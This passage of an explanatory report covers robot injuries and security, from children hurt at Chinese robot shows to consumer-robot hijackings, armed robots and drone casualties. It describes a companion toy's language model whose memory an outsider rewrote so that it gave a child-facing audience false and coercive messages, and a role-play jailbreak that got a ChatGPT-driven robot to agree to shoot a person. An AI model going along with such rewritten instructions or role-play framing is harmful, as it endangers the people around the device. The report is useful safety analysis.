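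The robot's kick knocked out one of the girl's teeth and loosened another, which then fell out. Two more came out during treatment because her gums were damaged, despite headlines that the robot had kicked out all four. Nobody knows yet whether her permanent teeth will grow normally. Her mother said the girl had lived mostly on liquid food for more than half a year. A scar is still visible after five laser treatments.

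On the AIS, lost teeth and a cut lip would probably count only as grade 1, the same as the bruising in Chengdu.

The museum blamed the operator, who worked for Anda Chuangzhan, the company that runs its exhibits. It said he had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. It also said the robot was rehearsing, not giving a scheduled public show, but that is a poor defence because an untested routine is a reason to keep children further away. According to the mother, there was no barrier or cordon, and nobody was keeping the children back. The family asked for the operator's training records and the robot's logs but had received neither by late August. Without the logs, outsiders can't check whether the operator chose the wrong movement or the robot travelled further than he expected.

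Anda Chuangzhan offered 20,000 yuan (a little under $3,000) on top of medical costs and called it humanitarian aid, not compensation, but the family wanted 150,000 yuan. Within days of the newspaper report, they settled on undisclosed terms, according to 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应：已与家属达成和解* (2026). No court or agency has publicly assigned fault. The company confirmed that the robot was made by Unitree, a large Chinese manufacturer, but did not name the model. The museum still puts on robot shows and says the Unitree robot usually dances and makes simple gestures.

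### The boy in Urumqi

On June 1, 2026, a humanoid robot in a clown wig was performing martial arts at an amusement park in Urumqi, Xinjiang, when its spinning kick hit a boy in the stomach and he doubled over in pain. A video of the kick spread worldwide, and many outlets identified the robot as a Unitree G1. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* says only that it was "likely" a G1 and that nobody has established the exact cause of the kick.

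The boy was not seriously hurt. TVB News reported in *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026) that his parents went to the police and that the park was criticised for not apologising. NDTV reported in *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* that his mother complained staff had been slow to react. These accounts contain no report of anyone accepting responsibility or being found liable.

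The parents also said that staff were operating the robot and that it was not autonomous, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) from RT en Español, a Russian state broadcaster. Their account fits the way such shows usually work, but it comes from a single report and gives only one side.

### Who or what controlled the kick

A kick of this kind is usually a fixed routine that an operator starts from a handheld controller and a neural network carries out. Engineers record a person performing the movement, then train the network in simulation to reproduce it without falling over. The network reads the robot's joint positions and balance and sends commands to the motors many times a second. Unitree says its G1's fighting moves come from motion-capture training, and that users can trigger them by controller, voice or their own body movements.

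The learned controller does not need a camera to keep the robot upright, and it cannot detect a child in front of the foot unless someone adds a separate system for detecting people. In Linyi, a representative of the rental company said the robot could not promptly stop its routine once it had received the command. Protecting people then depends on keeping them out of reach before the operator sends the command.

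None of the reports mentions a vision-language model or says that the robot chose to kick. But OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China*, another machine-written entry, partly attributes the Xiangyang injury to "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior", which conflicts with the museum's account that an operator made a mistake.

The two kicks are best classed as foreseeable misuse, because a maker that sells a robot able to perform a spinning kick can predict that somebody will start one too close to an audience. The Chengdu incident is harder to classify, because a robot that leaves its planned path may have a fault, and the magazine gives no cause. Researchers have found security flaws in Unitree's robots, so an outsider could also send a command.

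### How engineers predict injury from contact

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, is the usual reference for factory robots that work beside people. It limits the force and pressure (force divided by contact area) that a robot may apply to each region of the body. The limits for the face are 65 newtons, roughly the weight of a 6.6-kilogram object, and 110 newtons per square centimetre. A force of 65 newtons is well within the pressure limit if a padded part spreads it over two square centimetres, but exceeds the limit if a bolt head concentrates it on half a square centimetre.

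The specification also distinguishes clamping, where the robot traps part of the body, from a brief blow after which the body can move away. For most parts of the body, the force and pressure limits are twice as high for a blow as for clamping. The higher limits don't apply to the face or skull, and designers should prevent contact with these areas wherever reasonably practicable.

To predict the force of a blow, engineers treat the body as a mass behind a spring. The energy of the collision is ½μv², where v is the closing speed and μ combines the effective masses of the moving robot part (m_R) and the body region (m_H) through 1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H. The spring, with stiffness k, absorbs this energy as it compresses, reaching a peak force F. So F²/2k = ½μv², which gives F = v√(μk).

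This estimate assumes a robot the size of the G1, which Dezeen's *Unitree G1 Robot* lists at about 132 centimetres and 35 kilograms. It also assumes that the kicking leg weighs 6 kilograms and the foot moves at 3 metres per second; neither figure was measured in either accident. A 60-centimetre leg reaches that speed if it sweeps a quarter-turn in about a third of a second. The specification counts half the mass of the moving parts, so m_R is 3 kilograms. The body values below also come from the specification.

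| | Face | Abdomen |
|---|---|---|
| Effective mass of the body region | 4.4 kg | 40 kg |
| Stiffness | 75 N/mm | 10 N/mm |
| Predicted peak force | About 1,100 N | About 500 N |
| Limit | 65 N (clamping; no allowance for a blow) | 220 N (blow) |
| Force as a multiple of the limit | 17 | 2.3 |
| Foot speed at which the force reaches the limit | 0.18 m/s | 1.3 m/s |

The same kick therefore exceeds the limit by much more on the face than on the abdomen, which fits the difference between the two children's injuries. The result is only a rough guide, because real tissue does not behave like a simple spring under a hard blow, and teeth are much stiffer than a cheek.

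A robot near the public needs a cap on torque as well as speed, because even a slow-moving leg can push too hard. Dezeen reports a maximum joint torque of 120 newton-metres. At the end of a 60-centimetre leg, that can produce a steady push of 200 newtons, three times the limit for the face. Zhou Di, an engineer whom 胡 interviewed, said many shows do not reduce torque or range of movement because they want a more impressive performance.

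### Why adult limits don't cover a child's face

The limits are meant to keep contact at or below the onset of pain. The pressure values come from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed a probe against 100 healthy adults until they reported pain. The study did not include children, so it provides no pain threshold for a five-year-old's lip. It also measured only pain, so it provides no threshold for damage to the permanent teeth developing behind the milk teeth.

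Entering a young child's head mass of about 3.5 kilograms into the formula doesn't solve this, because the calculation still uses an adult's tissue stiffness and an adult's limit. The predicted force falls by only about 5 per cent, while the head's acceleration rises by about 20 per cent.

A spectator's height also affects where a kick lands. A five-year-old is about 110 centimetres tall, with a mouth roughly level with an adult's hip, so a kick that would bruise an adult's hip can hit the child in the teeth. An organiser who has rehearsed only with adults could easily miss this risk.

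In 2025, ISO moved the contact limits into part 2 of the revised ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots. The limits now carry more weight in factories, where employers can train workers and keep children out, but they still aren't limits for museums.

### Deaths and injuries in factories

Industrial robots have killed people for decades. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023), Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health found 41 cases in the national register of workplace deaths, or about 1.6 a year. Stationary robots accounted for 83 per cent of the deaths. In 78 per cent, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, and many of those workers were maintaining the robot at the time.

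Factories protect people by putting a fence around the robot, and opening the gate should stop it, so the danger is greatest for someone who has to go inside to repair, clean or test the machine, particularly if it still has power. In November 2023, an industrial robot in South Korea crushed a technician who was checking its sensor at a vegetable-packing plant. News reports said the robot had failed to distinguish him from a box of peppers.

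Sanders, Şener and Chen, in a 2024 study of severe injuries reported to the US federal workplace safety agency, found 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022, which caused 93 injuries. Stationary robots mostly amputated fingers or broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mostly broke legs and feet. These newer figures can't be combined with Layne's count to show a trend, because employers mainly report amputations, lost eyes and hospital admissions, and the agency does not cover every state.

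The worst outcomes in factories are far more severe than anything reported from the Chinese shows. Industrial arms can weigh hundreds of kilograms and are bolted to the floor, so they can crush a person against a fixed object. A 35-kilogram humanoid cannot deliver comparable force. But factory workers usually have some training and a fence between them and the robot, and the children in Xiangyang had neither. Nobody has published the number of shows or performance hours, so injury rates can't be compared.

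### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Figure, the US company whose humanoids use the Helix vision-language-action model, faces allegations about much larger forces. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California in November 2025. He said Figure had fired him that September, days after he made his most direct written safety complaints.

Gruendel alleged that in impact tests the company's Figure 02 robot produced about twenty times the force at which people feel pain, and more than twice the force he estimated would fracture an adult's skull. He also alleged that a malfunctioning robot had struck a steel refrigerator door beside an employee, leaving a gash about 6 millimetres deep in the door. According to him, Figure showed investors a safety plan and then cut it back after they invested.

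Figure replied that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were false. The complaint describes a near miss but no injury to a bystander. If the test results are accurate, they show what the motors can do, but provide little evidence of how likely Helix is to produce such a movement. The original test records would be better evidence about the disputed force than either side's description of them, though they would not show why Figure dismissed him.

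### Rules for robots that balance

The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027. Like the directive it replaces, it requires makers to design for reasonably foreseeable misuse. It adds duties to protect control systems against tampering and to address both dangerous contact and psychological stress where people and machines share a space. In one case of such stress, an elderly woman in Macao went to hospital after a robot startled her, TVB News reported.

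The regulation also requires an outside assessment when a system with "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning performs a safety function. This rule could cover a neural network that uses camera images to stop the robot when a child comes near, but probably not one that only performs the kick, because kicking isn't a safety function. A robot that can't detect people could therefore face a less strict assessment than one that can. The regulation excludes equipment made specifically for fairgrounds and amusement parks, but this exclusion probably doesn't cover a general-purpose humanoid hired for a show.

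Cutting the power makes a balancing humanoid fall, whereas a bolted-down arm stops. If the centre of mass of a 35-kilogram robot drops by 60 centimetres, the fall releases about 200 joules, roughly fifteen times the energy of the leg in the worked example. ISO 25785-1, which is still in development, is meant to set safety requirements for mobile robots that actively balance. Like ISO 10218, it is being written for industrial use. It needs to define a safe stop for these robots, perhaps a controlled crouch before the power goes off.

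In China, operators of show robots need no licence. A former rental worker told 胡 that a quick learner could master the controls in an hour or two. Luo Sikai, a lawyer quoted in the same article, said the company employing the operator should bear direct liability and the venue a secondary share. He thought the manufacturer should owe nothing unless someone proves a defect. He added that police issue a finding on fault after a car crash, but a family hurt by a robot usually has to go to court for one.

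That division puts too little pressure on manufacturers, who are in the best position to lock high-energy moves by default, limit torque in public settings and make routines interruptible. An operator with a remote control can't do any of this in the second before a kick lands.

A pilot scheme in a Beijing development zone requires commercial robot performances to have approval, safety staff on site and an electronic fence to keep the robot inside its area. Such a fence might have stopped the robot in Chengdu, but it would not have helped the boy in Linyi, who had walked into the robot's area. Zhou recommends hard barriers for kicks and arm swings, and their distance from the robot should allow for any steps it takes before lifting its leg.

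## Takeovers of consumer robots by outsiders

Unlike the operators at the Chinese robot shows, outsiders who take over consumer robots don't have permission to control them. In May 2024, intruders hijacked several Deebot X2 robot vacuums, made by the Chinese company Ecovacs, in American homes. They shouted racist abuse through the loudspeakers and used one vacuum to chase a dog.

### The Ecovacs hijackings

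The Australian broadcaster ABC uncovered the hijackings in October 2024. One victim, Daniel Swenson of Minnesota, heard his vacuum making noises like a broken radio signal, and the app showed that someone else was using its camera and remote control. He assumed it was a glitch, reset his password and restarted the vacuum. It immediately began moving again and shouting unmistakable slurs in front of his wife and 13-year-old son, according to heise online's *Vulnerability in Evovacs vacuum robots allows remote control by hackers*.

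A hijacked Deebot chased a dog in Los Angeles on the same day Swenson moved his own hijacked vacuum to the garage. Five days later, hackers used another Deebot to verbally abuse its owners in El Paso, Texas, until someone unplugged it. Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets* reports all three cases and notes that the total number of hijacked machines is unclear.

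These were deliberate attacks, unlike the crashes and kicks in the earlier cases. Swenson guessed from the voice that the intruder was a teenager, according to Cyber Daily's *Robot vacuum cleaners yell racial slurs, chase pets after cyber attack* (2024). There are no known injuries. The OECD's *Robot Vacuum Hacked to Hurl Racial Slurs* (2025), a machine-written incident entry, classifies the harm as verbal.

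Tripping over a hijacked robot vacuum is a more realistic danger than being hit by one. An intruder watching through the camera could park the vacuum at the top of a dark staircase, and an elderly person who tripped over it could break a hip. The vacuum can't hit anyone hard, because at an assumed 4 kilograms and 0.3 metres per second it carries about 0.18 joules, roughly one seventy-fifth of the energy in the humanoid kick estimated earlier.

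Swenson was more worried about the camera, because his children showered on the same floor. He was almost glad that the intruders had announced themselves instead of watching in silence. Owners are much less likely to notice silent intrusions, so the known cases probably overrepresent noisy pranks.

Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords leaked from other websites. That could explain how they got into the accounts, but the camera had a separate PIN. Security researchers had shown in December 2023 that only the phone app checked this PIN, so someone with a stolen password could get around it. The attackers may therefore have used both leaked passwords and the PIN flaw.

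The same researchers found that an attacker could take over some Ecovacs robots by Bluetooth from up to about 130 metres away. ABC confirmed the Bluetooth weakness on a vacuum whose owner had agreed to the test. OECD's *Robot Vacuum Security Breach Exposes Privacy Risks* (2024) uses press coverage of that test to list it as an incident involving a privacy violation, but it should not be counted as a malicious takeover.

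### Flaws that researchers found first

Researchers discovered the flaws in the table below, and no criminal use of them is known. The last column describes what each machine could do under an attacker's control.

| Machine | Where an attacker had to be | Machines exposed | Fix | Possible physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Romo vacuum | Anywhere online | Thousands | Automatic patches, by February 2026 | Tripping someone |
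| Shark vacuums | Anywhere online | Up to about 674,000 in one cloud region | On Shark's servers, July 2026 | Tripping someone |
| Energize Lab Eiliko toy | Anywhere online | About 68,000 | Company would not answer questions | Almost none from movement |
| Unitree Go2 robot dog | On the same network, or with access to the owner's phone app | Unknown | Firmware in February 2026, with one version probably left open | Knocking someone over |
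| Unitree G1 EDU humanoid | Within Bluetooth range | Unknown; tested on two | Cloud service in July 2026, firmware in September | Striking or falling on someone |
| Ghost Robotics Vision 60 robot dog | On the robot's own Wi-Fi | Unknown | None reported | Running into someone |

Tatar (2026) reported in *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Allowed Remote Camera and Data Access* that a flaw in DJI's Romo robot vacuum exposed live camera footage, microphone audio and maps of people's homes. Sammy Azdoufal found the flaw while trying to steer his own vacuum with a game controller, and said he could also drive other people's vacuums.

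Each Shark vacuum carried a digital certificate that identified it to the company's cloud service. The certificates granted far too many permissions, so an attacker who took one from a vacuum could send commands to others in the same region of the cloud. A researcher known as tokay0 bought two vacuums and used the certificate from the first to control the second remotely. On models with the right hardware, he could also get the camera feed, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

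According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), tokay0 watched one region for 24 hours and saw the serial numbers of more than 1.5 million vacuums. About 674,000 of them sent a reply associated with the command feature. He did not take over those vacuums. The 674,000 figure is an estimate of how many an attacker might have reached in that one region.

Shark's servers checked that a machine was genuine but not whether it was allowed to command another one. Such a mistake on a central service affects the whole fleet, and an attacker can exploit it without going near any of the homes. It can also be quick to repair. Shark fixed the permissions on its own servers, so owners did not have to install anything.

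### A toy with a rewritten memory

Energize Lab's Eiliko is a small companion robot that talks using a large language model. In October 2026, The Verge reported that Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the whole active fleet of 68,000 robots. The data included more than 31,000 children's profiles, according to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026).

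Azdoufal could also change what the toy said. With a reporter's cooperation, he altered her Eiliko's memory and the way its model responded. The toy then called her Martha, told her that her parents had died in a car accident and insisted that the Earth was flat. He said an attacker could make similar changes to every Eiliko at once.

Some of the model's safeguards still worked. The toy warned against getting into a stranger's car and gave a noncommittal answer when asked whether vaccines cause autism. In a later test, however, it issued sexually explicit and coercive commands.

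The toy is too small to hurt anyone by moving, so it would score close to zero on a severity scale based on contact force. But a child may do what a trusted toy suggests, such as leaving the house at night or swallowing something, and be hurt as a result. A threat model limited to collisions would miss this risk. Azdoufal's test did not measure how often children would obey the toy.

### Unitree's robot dogs and humanoids

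Unitree's robots are heavier, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into them. In March 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed that the company's older Go1 robot dog contained an undocumented remote-access service. Anyone with the right key could use it to control the dog over the internet. Unitree shut the service down.

That September, Makris and Finisterre also published UniPwn, a Bluetooth flaw affecting Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. The robots all used the same built-in encryption keys, so a key recovered from one worked on the others. The researchers went public after Unitree stopped answering them. Unitree later said it had completed most of the fixes.

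Two more Go2 flaws followed in February 2026. One let someone on the same network run programs on the robot dog without logging in, and the other could be exploited through altered data in the owner's phone app. According to Laflamme's *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (2026), Unitree received the first report on October 30, 2025, and released patched firmware on February 24, nearly four months later. Laflamme praised Unitree's security staff for responding promptly but thought the company needed more of them.

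Unitree will probably leave the network flaw open in the Go2's EDU version, because researchers and students buy that version to run their own code, and closing the flaw might remove something they paid for. A university lab therefore has to protect its network rather than rely on the robot's security. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, May 2026) describes a demonstration by the YouTuber Benn Jordan in which knowing the Wi-Fi password was enough to run arbitrary commands on a Unitree dog.

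A Go2 weighs about 15 kilograms. At 2.5 metres per second it has about 47 joules of kinetic energy, enough to knock over a small child or knock an adult's feet out from under them.

The G1 flaws, which Laflamme published on August 27, 2026, matter more for physical harm because they opened two independent routes to full control of the computer that runs the robot's movement. One route started from a nearby network, and the other worked over Bluetooth without pairing. Unitree's cloud service made the Bluetooth route possible by giving a robot's secret key to any customer with a valid account, without checking that the customer owned the robot.

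Unitree added the ownership check in July, before Laflamme published. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that the cloud-assisted route still worked for someone whose account was linked to the robot or who already had its key, which might include a former renter or employee. Unitree released firmware on September 1 that reportedly blocks the whole chain, but Laflamme has not tested it, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

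Laflamme called the attack "wormable", meaning that a hijacked G1 could infect another within range. He tested this on two robots in a single room, which showed that the attack can pass between robots but gave little indication of how far it would spread. The worst setting would probably be a show with several G1s and a crowd within Bluetooth range.

Nobody has used these flaws to make a G1 hit a person, but an attacker could trigger a kick like those that hurt children at the Chinese shows, or switch off the motors and let the robot fall.

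The Vision 60, a robot dog used by armed forces and security teams, has flaws similar to those of consumer robots. Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, published three of them. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its control page without logging in, then steer it or trigger its emergency stop. An attacker could also disconnect the real operator and keep them from regaining control. A remote stop button is therefore a poor safeguard against takeover, because the attacker may control the channel it uses.

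### Why a refusal does not stop a takeover

An intruder with full control of the G1's movement computer can send commands straight to the software that drives the motors, without going through the robot's language model. Safety training changes only what the model writes, so it would not prevent this kind of takeover, even if the model refused every dangerous request in a test, such as "kick that man". A jailbreak, or talking a robot dog into attacking, is different because the attacker has to get a harmful command out of the model.

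The Eiliko case falls somewhere in between. Azdoufal changed the model's memory and instructions, but the model still composed some of the answers, which is probably why it kept warning about strangers' cars. An attacker who can send words directly to the loudspeaker bypasses even that protection.

Protection against a takeover has to be something the intruder can't change. Motor drives can enforce a torque limit that the main computer can't raise, and a stop button on the robot's body can work without the network. Training the model to refuse harmful commands is still useful against misuse by the owner, who usually gives commands through the model.

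### A vulnerability score is not an injury grade

Security researchers catalogue flaws under CVE numbers, which are public identifiers. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, which announced an earlier catalogue, pointed out that the CVE list was designed to link databases and did not record a flaw's risk, impact or fix. Severity scores usually come from a separate system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10.

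In CVSS version 3.1, the basic score has one part for impact and one for ease of attack. For a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, the formulas are:

- Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)), where C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0.56 if the loss is high.
- Ease of attack = 8.22 × V × X × P × U, for the attacker's position, the attack's complexity, the privileges needed and whether a user has to do something.

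The score is the sum of the two, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. Suppose one flaw gives full control of a vacuum over the internet, another gives full control of a humanoid from Bluetooth range, and both are easy to exploit without a login. V is 0.85 for the vacuum and 0.62 for the humanoid, and the other three values are 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85 for both.

| | Vacuum | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
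| Impact | 5.87 | 5.87 |
| Ease of attack | 3.89 | 2.84 |
| CVSS score | 9.8 | 8.8 |
| Energy available to hurt someone | About 0.2 joules, in a bump | About 200 joules, in a fall |

The vacuum scores higher than the humanoid, although it has about a thousandth of the energy. CVSS is working as intended, since an attacker can reach the vacuum from another continent and see into a bedroom. But "critical" in a security advisory means a serious loss of control over a computer, and it can't be converted into an injury grade on the AIS. A company that fixed its robots' flaws strictly in order of score would repair this vacuum before the humanoid. The score also doesn't reflect how many machines share the flaw.

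Version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), released in 2023, has an optional label for flaws that could injure people, but the label doesn't change the score. Organisations can separately raise the score for their own equipment if an attack could endanger someone. Alias Robotics, a robot security company, proposed a scoring system that accounts for robot safety and a flaw's later consequences.

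On December 2, 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a database of publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and their AI software, with help from the security firm VicOne. The database also addresses physical safety. VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* describes the group as vendor-neutral, though VicOne sells security products and benefits from concern about such flaws.

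Modern Robotics & A.I. reported the first analysis, which used data up to November 16. Of the 1,134 records the group assessed, an attacker could exploit 897 (79 per cent) over a network or from nearby, and 8 required touching the hardware. The remaining 229 presumably require some other kind of access, such as an account on the machine.

For the 255 records specific to robots, the results were:

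- 167 (65 per cent) allowed an attack over a network with no login and no action by the user.
- 127 (50 per cent) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90 per cent for AI software.
- 81 (32 per cent) could have serious effects on physical safety, in the group's own judgement.

The lack of confirmed fixes is the most worrying result, though manufacturers may have repaired some flaws without announcing it. The 32 per cent is a share of flaws, not of robots or attacks, so a flaw in a laboratory prototype counts as much as one in a vacuum used in half a million homes. A manufacturer that invites researchers to look for flaws, as Unitree now does, will also accumulate more records than one whose robots nobody has examined.

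### The US restriction on foreign robots

On July 28, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List. Equipment on the list can't receive new FCC authorisations, which most electronic devices need before companies can sell them in the United States. The FCC acted on a determination by a group of national security agencies that the White House had convened, because the FCC can't add products on its own initiative.

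The agencies gave two reasons, which the FCC (2026) quotes in its public notice. They said that dependence on foreign robots creates a supply-chain weakness, and that the robots' network connections create a cybersecurity risk to critical infrastructure and therefore to people's safety. They warned that hostile actors could use the robots' data to spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots".

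The definition of advanced robotic devices is broad. According to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026), it covers machines that move on the ground, operate at a distance from their user and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station. The machines must also have a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software for functions such as movement or perception. The definition excludes connected cars, drones, many medical devices and fixed industrial arms.

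The FCC's ban clearly covers humanoids and robot dogs. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) reports that the FCC confirmed in later guidance that robot vacuums and lawn mowers are covered too. Consumer Reports quotes one of its policy specialists, who expects the ban to also affect toys that move around, although a light desktop toy would fall below the weight threshold.

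Whether a robot counts as "foreign-produced" depends on where it and its parts come from, not on the maker's nationality, so a US company that builds its robots in Asia faces the same restriction as Unitree. To avoid counting as foreign-produced, a robot generally has to be made in the United States, with domestic parts making up more than 65 per cent of component costs. The parts test generally does not apply to off-the-shelf commercial products.

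The listing affects only new models. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), people can keep using robots they own, shops can keep selling models the agency has already authorised, and federal agencies can still buy and use listed robots. Manufacturers can ask the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, for an exemption. The department had granted none for robots as of August (Allen, Egan and colleagues, 2026, *FCC Updates Covered List to Include Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices*).

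China's commerce ministry called on the United States to revoke the measure and threatened countermeasures. It accused the US government of defining national security too broadly and discriminating against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. FCC's "Covered List" expansion discriminates against Chinese products* (2026). The restriction formally applies to every foreign country, but Constantin (2026), in *FCC bans foreign robots and inverters over China fears*, also considers China the real target.

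The listing is mainly about spying, sabotage and supply chains. Remote takeover is a physical threat, but the FCC set no limits on force or speed and did not require a stop button. An exemption application must cover ownership, components, the origin of the software and plans to manufacture in the United States. Morgan Lewis's list of the required information does not include a security test or an assessment of how badly the robot could hurt someone.

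It is reasonable to consider who controls a robot's software, because a manufacturer can send new code to its whole fleet without exploiting any flaw, and a government might force it to do so. Patching won't remove that power. But where a robot is made only roughly indicates who controls its updates, and it doesn't indicate whether the robot has ordinary security flaws. For example, the Vision 60, made by the American company Ghost Robotics, had a control page with no login.

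The restriction also leaves existing robots in use, including any authorised models with known flaws. These robots still need patches, which the FCC's rules on listed equipment would have limited, so the agency issued a waiver allowing security and compatibility updates for previously authorised models until at least January 1, 2029. If the waiver lapses while people still use the robots, the restriction could make some takeovers easier by limiting security updates.

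## Robots given weapons

Someone who wants an armed robot can buy a robot, attach a weapon and give the orders themselves, without having to hack into one. This is deliberate misuse by the user, and the severity of a possible injury depends on the weapon rather than the robot's weight and speed. A walking humanoid has about 35 joules of kinetic energy, whereas a 4-gram rifle bullet at 900 metres per second has about 1,600 and delivers them to an area smaller than a fingertip.

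### A rifle that took spoken orders

In January 2025, a video spread online of an engineer known as STS 3D talking to a motorised rifle mount. When the engineer said that an attack was coming from the front left and front right, the rifle quickly turned and fired at nearby walls, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret*. News coverage of the video mentions no injuries.

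The mount used OpenAI's Realtime API, which lets outside software hold a spoken conversation with a model. Futurism reported that the model interpreted the engineer's words and gave the device a cheery voice, while motors aimed the gun. The engineer told the model where the attackers were, so it did not need to see anything or choose a target. Kowatek's *Viral ChatGPT-powered sentry gun gets shut down by OpenAI*, a reposted news article, likens the model to a "voice-activated remote control". That seems right, because a joystick could have sent the same commands. Even without the model, the mount could have killed someone in front of it if the gun had been loaded with live ammunition.

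### The humanoid with a pellet gun

In a video that news outlets picked up in December 2025, the presenter of the YouTube channel InsideAI handed a pellet gun to a humanoid robot called Max, which spoke through ChatGPT, and asked it to shoot him. *AI-powered humanoid robot shoots human after being persuaded* (Lam, 2025) reports that Max declined several times. The presenter then recast the request as role play. *Man asks Robot to shoot him!* (Al Bawaba, 2025) calls this a "simulation scenario" and reports that the robot fired at his chest without causing serious injury. Lam describes a high-velocity gun and Al Bawaba a low-powered one, but even a weak pellet gun can blind an unprotected eye.

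Role play is a familiar kind of jailbreak, but a language model that agrees to shoot has only produced text. Either software that turns the reply into movement or a person with a controller still has to raise the arm and pull the trigger. News coverage credited the robot with the shot without establishing which it was. If a person controlled the arm, the video shows a human firing the gun after a chatbot agreed to a game.

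One edited recording can't show how easily people can bypass AI safety measures, although NDTV's *YouTuber's AI Robot Safety Test Turns Shocking* took the video as a demonstration of this. PC Gamer's *YouTube channel discovers a good use case for AI-powered robots* calls it a "stunt", and viewers don't know how many takes there were. If a certain wording worked only 5 per cent of the time, someone who filmed 30 attempts would still have a 79 per cent chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of recording at least one success. Nothing suggests that InsideAI did this, but the finished video would look the same if it had.

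The staging also affects how the model's answer should be interpreted. The presenter wanted the robot to shoot him and had chosen a weapon unlikely to do much damage, so a model that treated the scene as an act would have been partly right. Controlled tests, in which researchers count refusals over many requests, are much better evidence of how often such wording works.

Other viral footage of armed robots is fake. O'Rourke, writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, traced one clip of a supposed military robot to a parody by a video studio, which had used computer graphics to replace a person with a robot.

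### Small drones in Ukraine

People use small drones more often than any other robot to hurt others deliberately, and the best record of the harm comes from the war in Ukraine. Most short-range drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which carry an explosive and send live video to a pilot who steers them into a target. The UN's human rights monitors verify civilian casualties and count those from short-range drones separately. The table combines the UN's 2025 figures for frontline areas, as reproduced by ReliefWeb, with monthly figures from UN News' *‘Hunted’ by drones* (2026), Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* and the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026).

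| Period | Civilians killed by short-range drones | Civilians injured by them | Share of all civilian casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 580 | 3,295 | 26% |
| June 2026 | 89 | 588 | 30% |
| July 2026 | 111 | 710 | 27% |
| October 2026 | 68 | 380 | 19% |

About one in seven of these casualties died. In July 2026 alone, short-range drones killed about eight times as many people as the 13 fatal Autopilot crashes in which driver misuse appeared to NHTSA to play a role. The true numbers are probably higher, because the monitors can't reach every place. A temporary local ceasefire in the Kherson region may explain part of the decline by October.

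There is also good evidence of intent. A UN bulletin from June 2025 documented operators deliberately attacking people who were driving, cycling, walking or trying to evacuate, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia's short-range drone strikes cause over 3,000 civilian casualties in Ukraine*. Civilians told UN monitors they felt hunted. An FPV drone pilot watches the target until the last moment, so an attack on a cyclist is harder to explain as a mistake.

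Far more soldiers are hurt. *Russian Blood and Treasure*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that Russia suffered 30,000 to 34,000 casualties a month in 2026. AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026) reports that a Latvian intelligence service attributed 70 to 80 per cent of casualties on both sides to drones. Together, these estimates imply roughly 21,000 to 27,000 Russian casualties from drones each month. CSIS also cites estimates that put drones' share of casualties above 90 per cent.

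These are rough numbers from institutions in countries that support Ukraine. They don't apply to the whole war, because drones caused under 10 per cent of casualties at first, according to Euromaidan Press' *Tanks hide, evacuations take days, and drones cause 80% of casualties* (2026). A drone that hits an enemy soldier is working as its operator intended, which is not misuse unless the maker had forbidden it. The military figures are evidence of how much harm cheap armed robots can cause when many people fly them.

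### Drone attacks by armed groups

Non-state armed groups have used small drones for about a decade. In October 2016, a booby-trapped Islamic State drone killed two Kurdish fighters who were examining it in northern Iraq. The group then dropped grenade-sized bombs from modified commercial drones during the battle for Mosul. In August 2018, two drones carrying explosives exploded near a parade in Caracas where Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, was speaking, injuring seven soldiers. Mexican cartels have used drones to drop explosives on rivals and security forces.

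In July 2024, an explosive dropped from a drone killed a ten-year-old boy in south-west Colombia. In August 2025, a drone attack on a Colombian police helicopter killed at least 12 officers. The authorities blamed factions of the former FARC guerrilla movement for both attacks.

None of these attacks is known to have depended on a language model. The attackers needed a drone and an explosive.

### What onboard AI does in 2026

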